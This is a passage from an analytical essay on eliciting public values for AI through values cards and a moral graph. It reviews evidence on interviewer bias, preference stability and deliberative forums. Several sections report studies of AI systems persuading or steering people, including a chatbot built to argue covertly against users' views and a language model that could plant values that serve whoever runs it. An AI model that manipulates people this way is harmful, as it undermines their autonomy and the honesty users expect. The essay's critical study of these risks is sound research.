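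The Institute also worried that the interview might work better for Europeans and Americans than for Nigerians, and better for people used to introspection. Those people would end up with richer cards, which other participants might judge wiser.

Merging introduces a less obvious bias, because the first person to express a value supplies the card for everyone later matched to it. If most merging happened during the interviews, around 400 of the roughly 485 people who reached a card saw one based on someone else's conversation.

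Other formats have similar problems. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the ready-made criteria in CoVal may anchor people's answers. For example, someone who had never thought about neutrality might rate it +6 because it was on the screen. The researchers also acknowledge that the choice of prompts determines which trade-offs become visible.

### Approving a draft is easier than correcting it

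In its 2023 post, the Institute warns under the heading "Leading the Witness" that the chatbot could inspire people with cards that don't represent their true position, or even plant false values that serve whoever runs the system. It attributes this risk to the features that keep discussions calm, namely a restricted vocabulary and a language model that helps each person put her thoughts into words.

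A participant can approve a polished card just by saying yes, but to disagree with it she has to notice what is wrong, work out what she would rather have, and explain it to a chatbot.

Jakesch and colleagues measured how machine-written suggestions influence people in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. People with an assistant argued for its side more often, and were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

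The influence on a values card should be smaller, because GPT-4 was told to summarise what people said, not to argue. But while most people already have some opinion about social media, few have probably ever listed what they pay attention to when advising a stranger. A participant who has no wording of her own to compare with the card may not be able to tell whether it is accurate or only plausible. The woman whose card was titled "Religious Adherence" accepted its references to feelings of loyalty and blessing, although she had mentioned neither.

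Some people also tend to agree with whatever a survey puts to them. In an American experiment from the 1970s, the sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser asked one group whether individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and about 60% agreed. They asked another group whether social conditions are more to blame, and about 57% agreed. Either result alone would have looked like a clear majority for one side.

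The designers answer the warning by saying that people can edit their cards until they are satisfied and that, as the Meaning Alignment Institute says in its trial report, an outside group can audit the step from conversation to card. Auditing is an advantage over ordinary ratings, which leave no conversation to check. An auditor would spot "loyalty and blessing" immediately, but can't know what the woman would have said if the chatbot had asked different questions.

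The option to edit a card protects participants only if they use it. The Institute reports that participants endorsed their cards even more strongly than their own earlier answers as representing what they care about. The interview may have helped them find better words, or they may have preferred the more fluent text.

### Each story argues for one direction

The risk is greater with the transition stories, because the designers told GPT-4 to make each move look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues list this among the study's limitations and call for more research on how much a convincing story can sway people. They suggest that real stories from participants' conversations might replace the generated ones. That would avoid invented stories, but people who have changed their minds also usually describe the change as progress.

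If participants approve of a story about moving from value A to value B, it could be because B is the fuller value or because the story was well written. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to show other participants an equally well-written story about moving from B to A.

Suppose that some people approve of any well-written story, and that everyone else judges the cards and approves of only one direction. Adding the two approval rates then counts the first group twice and everyone else once, so subtracting 100% from the sum gives the share of people in the first group.

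| Approve A to B | Approve B to A | Approve any story | Share of the others who favour B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 30% | 71% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 50% |

The first column is the same in every row, so answers to the usual question can't show whether people strongly support B or are evenly split. On the crime question, the same arithmetic gives 17% who agree with either statement. The rest split 52 to 48, far from the 60% majority in the first group.

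The calculation gives a minimum for how many people approve of any story they are shown, because someone who thinks neither move is a gain will reject both stories and lower the total.

The trial could have included this test without recruiting more participants. If participants made about 1,500 judgements and half were of reversed stories, the researchers could have estimated the overall share who approve of anything to within about five percentage points. They would have had too few votes to estimate this for each pair, but they would have known how far to trust the stories in general.

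The Meaning Alignment Institute already has a reason to test reversed stories. It hopes that people could check values added by a more capable system, but says this depends on an AI being unable to produce moral reasoning that "sounds good" for arbitrary transitions. Reversed stories would test whether an AI can do this. The trial report describes the two dropped edges as "bidirectional", so a few pairs may have had stories in both directions, but neither account of the trial describes a systematic comparison.

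### How far the evidence on AI persuasion applies

AI systems that try to persuade people can change their answers considerably in a short conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a British policy position from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader, and rate it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, about as long as a whole session in the American trial. People who talked to an AI system moved about 13 points further towards the position than people who chatted about something non-political. Elite debaters moved people about 8 points, and ordinary people about 5.

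Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, the systems made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against them. In the published interview from the American trial, GPT-4 asked questions and made hardly any factual claims, so this kind of influence should be weak there.

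Questions and stories can still persuade, though. Human persuaders as a group changed minds, and in 71% of their conversations they reported relying more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations weren't more persuasive than the factual ones.

The effects also faded. Among people whom Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This is less reassuring for a values exercise than for elections, because the exercise records people's answers within minutes and a participant's vote stays in the graph even if she later returns to her old view.

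*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a chatbot with a hidden bias. The researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. The hidden arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the open conversation moved it by 21.

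This suggests that an interviewer with a slight bias won't change many people's positions on abortion. It is weaker evidence about the cards, because Velez and colleagues measured views on a policy, whereas the interview helps people describe something they may never have put into words. A participant can keep her opinion and still approve a card that leaves it out.

*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which researchers had an AI system try to strengthen some people's political views and weaken other people's. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, with no sign of strengthening. If interviews about values have a similar effect, someone who arrives with a firm conviction may leave less sure of it and readier to accept a milder card, which would look like the discovery of a deeper value. The effect may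 not carry over to the American trial, however, because its chatbot had no instructions to weaken anyone's views.

The transition stories are much more like the open conversation. The participant has to read each story, which stays on a single subject and argues for one answer. She can't reply, but that may not reduce the story's influence much. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found no evidence that tailored messages or conversations with an AI system were much more persuasive than one generic message.

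Even a story that has only a modest effect on votes could add many false edges to the graph. If people are evenly divided about two cards, 15 votes will produce a majority in the story's direction half the time. If the story moves votes by ten points, half the effect of the open conversation, that rises to about 79% of the time. A stricter cutoff would reduce the number of false edges, but it would also remove some real ones.

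### Scales, majority votes and disagreement

Designers can also change a result after everyone has answered. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. They then trained seven models on the toxicity ratings, processing the ratings differently for each model.

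| What the researchers did with the ratings | Average drop in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating on the five-point scale | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings for each answer | 0.229 |
| Kept every rating, reduced to three points | 0.225 |
| Kept every rating, reduced to agree or disagree | 0.198 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Took one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Used only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

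Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and the five-point scale reduced it 22% more than the two-point version. Everyone had originally answered on five points, so the second comparison shows what is lost when researchers simplify the answers, but not how people would have answered a form with only two options. Ali and colleagues cite survey research that found a question's format affects how readily people agree and how often they choose extremes.

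The rule for combining ratings affected toxicity scores more than the choice of raters did. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. Scores differed by 0.084, more than twice as much, between models trained on every rating and models trained on the majority's. Even a developer who recruited a balanced sample of raters could therefore change the model by choosing how to combine their ratings.

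Part of the difference may come from the amount of data. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so requiring full agreement probably left only about 260 of the 1,761. But averaging worked nearly as well as keeping all the ratings, even though it reduces each answer's ratings to a single number, as majority voting does. This suggests the disagreement itself contained useful information.

Less toxic results don't necessarily represent the raters more faithfully, though. Another language model scored the results, and some of the raters may have thought that the original answers were fine. The experiment shows that the choice of rule affects the results, but it doesn't show which rule the public would choose.

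The moral graph drops contested edges, so it is more like the rule that required agreement than the one that kept every rating. Hitzig and colleagues describe turning many people's ratings into one score as "inherently biased", because each method favours a different idea of whose preferences should count. As a precaution, designers could rank the cards under several rules and publish which winners stay the same. If "Informed Autonomy" wins under only one rule, readers should know that its win depends on the designers' choice of rule.

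### A trial that would measure the influence

A new trial could estimate several of these influences at once by randomly varying what participants get.

| What varies | Result that would suggest influence |
|---|---|
| The model that interviews people and writes cards | Different models produce different values from similar people |
| Human or chatbot interviewer | One kind of interviewer produces more cards about duties, or more about feelings |
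| One item on the card that the participant never mentioned | Most people leave it in |
| The participant's own card or a stranger's | Many people say that the stranger's card represents them |
| Direction of the transition story | The two approval rates add up to well over 100% |

Random assignment to different models is important because models differ in how much they influence people. If one model conducts every interview, researchers can't separate its influence from the public's values. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models in two experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

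Each model would need its own pool of cards. Otherwise the software would match people interviewed by one model to cards written by another, and the groups would look more alike than they are. The researchers should also run two separate pools with the same model to measure how much the cards from two random groups of people differ by chance. With 250 people per group, a gap of about nine percentage points in how often a type of value appears would be hard to attribute to chance.

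Human interviewers would influence participants too, so they wouldn't provide a neutral standard. They would be most useful in a study that separates the interview from the writing by testing all four combinations of a person or a chatbot conducting the interview and a person or a chatbot writing the card. If cards leave out religious duties whenever a chatbot writes them, whoever asked the questions, the problem is in the drafting, but if the duties disappear whenever a chatbot asks the questions, the problem is in the interview. At 15 minutes each, 250 human interviews would take a little over 60 hours.

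The planted item would show whether people check their cards. For the girl's question about abortion, the researchers might add "moments when she can laugh at her situation" to a card about finding a mentor. Few people would want that item if they noticed it. If most participants left it in, their approval of the other items would be little evidence that they wanted those.

The stranger's card, a decoy for the whole summary, should be just as well written and come from someone who discussed the same prompt but gave an opposing first answer. In the American trial, 95% of people said that their merged card represented them well. That 95% would be impressive if only 20% said the same of a stranger's card, but if 80% did, most of it would reflect how agreeable the cards are. Before participants left, the researchers would have to tell them about the decoys and planted items and give them their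 real cards to correct.

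## Do the answers show what people want?

If a new trial found that participants had read their cards, rejected the decoys and judged the stories on their merits, a developer would know that those people had approved those texts on that day. Developers usually want to claim more, for instance that the public wants a model to behave this way. The table lists some claims a developer might make about a participant who approved a card on letting the girl make her own choice, roughly in order of how hard they are to support.

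| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| She approved this text today | Her answer, and a check that she read the card |
| She would approve it next month | A second interview, with no reminder of her first card |
| People like her would approve it too | A sample whose recruitment doesn't depend on traits that affect the answer |
| She would like the answers a model gives by it | Her ranking of real replies, without knowing which card each one follows |
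| She would still endorse it on full reflection | No direct test exists. Researchers can see whether time and information move people towards the same answer |

Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support the next. In the American trial, 95% of participants said their merged card represented them well, which supported only the claim in the top row.

### Wanting and valuing

People often want things they don't value. In a 1975 paper, the philosopher Gary Watson gave the example of a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent's face with the racket. The player sees nothing good in doing so, however strong the urge. Watson distinguished what motivates a person from what that person judges worth doing.

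Harry Frankfurt had explained such conflicts using the idea of desires about desires, such as a smoker's wish to stop wanting cigarettes. Watson objected that this wish is itself only a desire, so Frankfurt needed to explain why it should count as the smoker's own view when the craving doesn't. On Watson's account, the smoker's own view depends on what she judges to be good.

The girl may want to hear that everything will be fine, and also value people who are honest with her. If she ranks the soothing reply first, a developer can't tell from the ranking whether she was following the want or the value. Rankings also don't always reflect what people want. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites experiments in which people who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it norms they thought desirable.

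A values card is meant to record valuing in roughly Watson's sense, because it keeps only what the participant considers part of living well. But a person can sincerely say she values patience yet seldom show any. The chatbot partly checks for this by asking her for a story from her own life.

Some philosophers think people can be wrong about what is good for them, even in their considered values. Peter Railton argued in 1986 that what is good for someone is what a fully informed, clear-thinking version of him would want him to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk. Lonnie is dehydrated and milk will make him worse, so a better-informed Lonnie would want him to want clear fluids. Applying Watson's distinction wouldn't reveal this mistake, since Lonnie may well judge that milk is what he needs.

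Critics such as Connie Rosati doubt that a fully informed person would have a single point of view to consult. To advise the girl, her informed self would have to know what it is like to raise this child and what it is like not to. Living either life might change how she saw the other, and her informed self could end up so different from her that the actual girl would have little reason to defer to it.

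The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a related proposal, called coherent extrapolated volition, that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the AI would have to work this out by watching people and simulating their wishes, and nobody could inspect the result. They would rather write down what people care about now.

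A card is meant to capture what someone values, not what she would want if she were fully informed. The moral graph goes a little further, because an edge is supposed to show how a person's values improve as she learns. But other participants make that judgement. An edge leading from her card shows what they consider an improvement, and she might learn everything they know and still disagree.

Railton's theory also concerns what is good for Lonnie himself, whereas the participants in the trial said how to advise someone else, so even a perfect record of their values wouldn't establish what is good for the girl.

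### Opinions that people form when asked

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on some issues, people's answers in one survey interview were only weakly related to their answers in the next. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists, including Paul Slovic, later argued that people often construct a preference when they are questioned, from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, someone may choose A over B when offered both, but give B the higher score on a numerical scale.

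In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for both problems in ratings of model answers. They searched PRISM, a dataset of people's conversations with language models, for pairs of nearly identical exchanges that the same person had scored from 0 to 100. In 136 of 683 pairs, the two scores were at least 15 points apart. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another.

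Ghafouri and colleagues think the first person had no real preference about a greeting. The second may have been thinking about balance on one occasion and evasiveness on the other, both reasonable concerns. Some of these gaps may simply reflect how PRISM collected scores. Participants scored replies next to other replies, so a greeting could get a low score because the alternatives were better.

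Such inconsistencies would matter less if they cancelled out across a crowd. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher than the less consistent half. Leaving out the most inconsistent people reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters, but not that the consistent ones had better judgement, because someone who rates almost everything as extremely harmful will also look very consistent.

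People probably construct much of their answer during the interview for a values card, because it asks them to describe something they have seldom put into words. That needn't be a fault. Taylor thought that people partly shape what matters to them when they articulate it, so a participant may leave the interview with a clearer value than she brought. If so, she should still hold it some weeks later, when she no longer has the chatbot's phrasing in front of her.

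Her ability to explain the card is weaker evidence than it seems. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. Four times per person, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer explaining that Lucifer is called the morning star because of the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

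Those texts were unfamiliar, and the participants had little reason to care about them. But *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) reports a similar result for moral opinions. The study used a paper survey that secretly reversed two of each person's answers. 69% of participants missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. This is also a warning for projects that collect people's reasons, because people can argue well for an answer using reasons that didn't lead them to it.

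### Would they give the same answer next month?

The best evidence on stability comes from a moral question quite unlike the girl's, about which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) gave people the same cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order of the details. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 people, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time in easy cases and 86% to 88% of the time in controversial ones. Only five people never changed an answer.

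The 86% rate measures how often a person's answer matches their own most common one. If someone picks the same patient 86% of the time, her answers on any two occasions will match only about 76% of the time. When an exercise asks only once, there is no way to tell whether the answer is the person's usual one.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason people change their answers. In one controversial case, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave a different answer than usual and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. People changed their answers most when the two patients were nearly equal by the respondents' own standards, and those are the cases where a developer most needs guidance.

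Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks dropped out before their third session. Those who stayed were probably more conscientious, so the rate among the public may be higher.

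Ratings of model answers may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days to compare 75 pairs of replies they had already judged. They preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first called one reply much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. Some of the other 32% may have been ties, and a sample of ten gives only a rough estimate. The replies differed in how they used personal information, not in their moral stance.

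None of these studies retested values cards, which may well get more stable answers. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes unstable choices between actions from preferences between values, such as equality and efficiency. A doctor could care about both for her whole career and still hesitate whenever they conflict. But answers can also be stable because a card is vague. Almost everyone would approve "Be kind" every month, but that consistency wouldn't make the card more useful for guiding the model.

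A useful retest would therefore need a new interview. The software could measure how often a participant's old and new cards matched the same canonical card, and how often cards from two different people who had discussed the same prompt did. If the first rate were barely higher than the second, the cards would mostly reflect how the conversation happened to go.

Some changes in people's answers would be improvements. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer features of the patients as the sessions went on. These people may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired, and their choices alone couldn't show which. A model should follow the later answers if people had worked out what mattered, but probably the earlier ones if they were tired.

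An interview has an advantage over a ranking here because the chatbot can show the participant both of her cards and ask what changed. If she can name something she had overlooked, we can be more confident that the new card shows what she wants better than the old one does. The swapped answers are a reason for caution, since people may explain a change of mind that never happened. Researchers could show some participants a false "old" card to measure how often this happens.

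### Two women approve the same card

Even a stable value doesn't determine which reply a person will like. Suppose Dina and Ruth both approve a card about autonomy, under which the model should look for ways to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. They then read two replies to the girl's question.

One reply lists continuing the pregnancy, adoption and abortion, with the legal time limit and a phone number for each. The other asks how she is feeling, whether anyone is pressuring her, and what her faith means to her in this decision. It also offers to give her the facts whenever she wants them. Dina ranks the list first, and Ruth ranks the questions first.

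| What they disagree about | Dina's view | Ruth's view |
|---|---|---|
| What most threatens a free choice | The girl doesn't know her options | People around her are pushing her |
| What counts as an agenda | Asking about her faith | Presenting abortion as one option among three |
| What a delay would cost | Possibly one of her options | Very little, and she needs to calm down |
| Abortion itself | A decision like other medical decisions | Wrong, although the decision is hers |

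Both women have read the card correctly. Their disagreement about pressure and delay is partly factual, and evidence about girls in this position might narrow it. A more detailed card could specify whether asking about faith counts as an agenda. But their views on abortion affect what each considers neutral, and more detail about autonomy won't change that.

If the model follows the card by giving the list, the developer can truthfully tell Ruth that it used a value she approved, but she will still think it gave the girl a bad answer. Neither woman chose between the two readings. In training, a human rater or a language model scoring replies against the card would make that choice. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites research showing that raters have a lot of discretion when they apply a principle, and that they differ in how they use it.

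There is little evidence on how closely people's principles match their rankings. Bell and colleagues counted how often some themes came up in their two datasets, one of general principles and the other of reasons for preferring a reply.

| Theme | Mentioned in general principles | Mentioned in reasons for a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | 25.5% | 3.6% |
| Fairness | 11.5% | 0.7% |
| Safety | 10.7% | 2.5% |
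| Directness | 8.3% | 14.2% |

The comparison shows that the two questions collect different material. The two columns come from different people, and a request to explain a topic gives a rater little reason to mention fairness, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone contradicts their principles by talking about fairness and then rewarding directness.

Hitzig and colleagues came closer by asking the same people for both rankings and criteria, but they used the whole crowd's criteria to predict the rankings. A comparison relevant to Dina and Ruth would use each person's own ratings to predict her own ranking. If people often ranked first a reply that did badly by their own criteria, a developer would have to decide whether to trust the criteria or the ranking. If people who gave the same ratings ranked the replies very differently, that would suggest the criteria left too much undecided.

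People sometimes like a principle but not the replies it produces. Many users would probably agree that an assistant should draw on what it knows about them. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants compared replies to their own past questions, written with and without access to personal details they had supplied. When the model was instructed to use those details where relevant, participants preferred the personalised reply 39% of the time and the other one 42% of the time. When it was instructed to personalise as much as possible, the figures were 35% and 49%. The researchers didn't first ask participants whether they liked the principle, so this is only indirect evidence of a gap between the principles people endorse and the replies they prefer. Still, developers should test replies before claiming that a model does what people want.

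### Who was asked?

The Institute's 500 participants were matched to the American population only on age, sex and politics. People who sign up for paid online tasks may be unusually comfortable typing their thoughts to a chatbot, and someone who distrusts AI on religious grounds may never see the invitation. The recruitment site also accepts only adults, so a sixteen-year-old girl with this question could not have taken part.

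The designers have good reasons for their doubts about how well their process would work in countries such as Nigeria. In the Moral Machine experiment, published in 2018, people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare. The preference for saving the young over the old was weaker in many East Asian countries.

The study behind CoVal averaged only about 37 participants per country outside the United States, so the result for one of those countries has a margin of error of around 16 percentage points. Hitzig and colleagues later had 297 newcomers from 31 countries rank replies. The crowd's criteria predicted the newcomers' preferences about as well as those of returning participants, which is mildly encouraging. But with fewer than ten newcomers per country on average, the criteria could have failed badly in several countries without changing the overall result much.

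People in different places may interpret the same question differently, and a larger sample wouldn't show whether they had. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both raters can answer consistently, so a retest won't reveal the difference. A card with a detailed list should be clearer than a single word, but "making her own choice" could still mean deciding alone in one country and deciding after the family has talked in another. Before comparing approval rates, researchers would need to ask people in both places to describe a reply that follows the card.

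### How a person should act and how an AI should

Klingefjord and colleagues mention therapy as an example of work in which a person and a language model may need different values.

Suppose an experienced therapist describes what she attends to with a frightened client. She looks for moments when staying silent lets the client find her own words, and for signs that the client relies on her enough to say something painful. Both could be excellent guides for the therapist, but a text chatbot can't sit in silence with the client. The client could easily come to rely on it, since it is available at any hour and never ends the session, and it may have no supervisor to notice when that reliance becomes unhealthy. She might be better off with a model that tries to connect her with other people.

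OpenAI's concern about scale also applies here. If a therapist leans slightly towards advising people to leave unhappy marriages, her clients can compare her advice with what others tell them. A model with the same tendency could give that advice to millions of couples. Klingefjord and colleagues note that models are already in situations no human has been in, because they can talk with hundreds of millions of people. People can't answer questions about those situations with stories from their own lives.

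The trial's interview mixed questions about ChatGPT with questions about the participant's own choices. Researchers could separate the two by asking some participants, chosen at random, what they would attend to if the girl came to them, and asking the rest what they would want a model to attend to. If the answers agree, personal experience is probably a reasonable guide for the model. If not, the developer should show participants both cards and ask which one the model should follow.

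## Does the process count as deliberation, and does its result have authority?

A developer that asks people one at a time which card a model should follow collects private opinions. Many political theorists would want those people to deliberate first, by talking to one another. They think an opinion tested against other people's objections has a better claim to guide a decision that affects everyone. Klingefjord and colleagues describe the American trial as a deliberation process too. They argue that the transition stories partly substitute for a discussion, because each voter reads the reasoning behind a move before judging it.

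In *Between Facts and Norms* (1992), the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in a rational discussion. In such a discussion, everyone with something relevant to say can take part and has an equal chance to speak, people mean what they say, and nothing influences them except the better argument. Habermas knew that real discussions fall short of this demanding standard.

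In *When the People Speak* (2009), the political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, uses a standard for deliberation that organisers can check. It covers whether participants have accurate information, whether people with other views answer each side's arguments, and whether the group includes the main positions found in the population. Participants should also weigh the arguments sincerely and judge them on their merits, whoever makes them.

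The card process does well on the last of these. Cards are anonymous, so nobody can dismiss one because a Republican or an evangelical wrote it. But participants can't reply to one another. The woman behind the "Religious Adherence" card couldn't tell the people who ranked another card above hers that the chatbot had left out the sanctity of life, and they couldn't ask her what a model should say to a Muslim. Each story also gives reasons for only one direction, and no one has a chance to object.

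Klingefjord and colleagues compare their mechanism to Wikipedia, where a large group works on a shared document and approves it. But Wikipedia's editors can change each other's text and argue about the changes on a talk page. Participants in the trial could not edit or debate another person's card. A modest fix would be to let each voter write an objection to a story and show it to later voters, along with a reply from someone who holds the card. People could do this at different times, without meeting.

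### What changes when people discuss chatbots

Fishkin's own method is the deliberative poll. Researchers survey a sample of the public, have the participants discuss an issue in small groups and question experts, then survey them again. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports on a deliberative poll about chatbots, which Stanford ran with Meta over a weekend in October 2023.

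The 1,545 participants came from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and deliberated separately by country. They considered 38 proposals, with arguments for and against, and talked by video. Software managed the speaking queue, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened when people were uncivil. Another 1,108 people answered both surveys without joining a discussion.

| Opinion among American participants | Before | After |
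|---|---|---|
| Oppose using past conversations without telling the user | 35.7% | 51.8% |
| Want a chatbot to say that it is a bot in every reply | 33.6% | 19% |
| Want it to draw on the user's local organisations, unless they conflict with human rights or marginalise some groups | 50.2% | 63.3% |
| Want to limit it to friendly companionship, without romance | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| Want chatbots to be humanlike | 39.4% | 43.4% |

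These before-and-after changes don't subtract any change among people who didn't take part in the discussions. Some of them look like changes of mind. On past conversations, opposition rose by 16 points while support fell by almost 10, so undecided people taking a side can't explain the whole rise in opposition. Other shifts may mostly reflect people forming a first opinion. Support for keeping an entertaining chatbot to its role rose from 42.7% to 58.3%, but the share who said they didn't know fell by almost 11 points.

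Participants also learned about chatbots. In Germany, Spain and the United States, the share who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by between 16 and 21 percentage points. This is an advantage over the card process, which gave participants no information about how a model works or the effects of giving millions of people the same advice.

The weekend format makes it harder to get a representative sample, though. The polling firm interviewed 16,344 people to find the 1,545 participants, or about 9%. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by characteristics such as age, gender and education, and say the results apply to each country's general population. But weighting can't correct for whatever makes some people more willing than others to spend a weekend talking about chatbots.

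More discussion doesn't necessarily produce clearer instructions either. The girl's church is a local organisation, so the third proposal in the table applies to her question about abortion. But both sides of the abortion dispute appeal to human rights, and the proposal doesn't specify how much weight a model should give her church.

Later forums have covered broader subjects and more countries. CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* describes one with about 900 people in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey. In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, which act on a user's behalf. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants were cautious about agents doing medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if the user had to approve the final action. They also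 wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) adds that they preferred this to having agents infer those norms from location or language. In the girl's case, this preference would favour asking what her faith means to her.

*Beyond Polarization* (2026) found that the support people voiced in discussion strongly predicted how their group's opinions later shifted. The link was stronger when people justified their support well, but not when their arguments were new. This is what one would expect if people in such groups responded to reasons rather than drifting towards whoever talks most. However, the finding is a correlation, and good arguments may come more often from the side a group already favours. The card process produces no exchanges in which anyone could look for this pattern.

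Time probably matters too. Johnson's *Can Deliberation Revitalize Democracy?* describes how 12 hours of discussing contentious political issues moved participants towards consensus across party lines. The median session in the American trial lasted 15 minutes.

### A machine that writes the group's statement

The Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built to help people find common ground, falls between the two designs. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain how it works:

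1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and the software combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes in an election.
4. The group members rank the best drafts and write critiques of the winner.
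5. The system writes new drafts that take the critiques into account, and the members vote again.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that more than 56% of participants preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators. Groups were less divided afterwards. The AI's first statement weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers, and its revised statement gave the minority somewhat more than its proportional share.

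The participants never speak to each other, so the process isn't a discussion in Fishkin's sense. Tessler and colleagues note that privacy may help people be frank but may also weaken trust and empathy. Still, a participant can write that a statement misrepresents her and then see whether the next version is better.

| | Moral graph | Habermas Machine | Deliberative poll on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
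| What people respond to | Values cards and a story for each move | A statement written for their group | Proposals, experts and each other |
| How they can respond | Mark cards; answer yes, no or not sure | Rank statements and write critiques | Speak, ask questions and rate proposals |
| Who answers them | Nobody, after the interview | The machine, with a new draft | Other participants and experts |
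| Time | About 15 minutes in all | About 15 minutes per question | A weekend |
| Result | A ranking of values | A statement for the group | Opinions before and after |

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also discusses Volpe's objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation. On Volpe's reading, Habermas never said that people should deliberate in order to reach consensus. A group that has understood exactly why it disagrees may have deliberated very well. The Habermas Machine could write a statement of that disagreement, but selecting the statement people are most likely to endorse may favour a milder one. The same worry applies to an interview that turns "abortion is murder" into a card that both sides can accept.

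### When is agreement evidence that a value is right?

Suppose 12 of 15 voters agree that one card is fuller than another. Whether their agreement is evidence that they are right depends partly on what makes a value right.

There may be a correct answer that doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and voters may be more or less good at finding it. In 1785, Condorcet worked out when a majority is worth trusting in such cases, a result now called the jury theorem. If three voters are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 15 such voters, the majority is right about 79% of the time, and with 101, about 98%.

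The theorem also works in reverse. If each of the 15 voters is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 21% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

Agreement counts as evidence only if there is some other reason to think the voters do better than chance. There is such a reason when the question is what helps a frightened teenager, because many adults have been frightened teenagers or have looked after them, and they have seen what worked. But when the question is whether abortion kills a person, each side thinks the other is systematically mistaken, and no record of past answers shows who has been right more often. Someone who believes that most Americans are wrong about abortion therefore has no reason to change her mind when a survey shows that most disagree with her.

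The theorem also requires independent mistakes, and the trial's design makes these unlikely. All the voters on a pair of cards read a story that GPT-4 wrote. If the story misleads one of them, it will probably mislead others in the same way. Suppose that half of the stories are helpful and half are misleading:

| Story | Each voter is right | A majority of 15 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 80% of the time | Almost always |
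| Misleading | 40% of the time | 21% of the time |
| Average over both | 60% of the time | 60% of the time |

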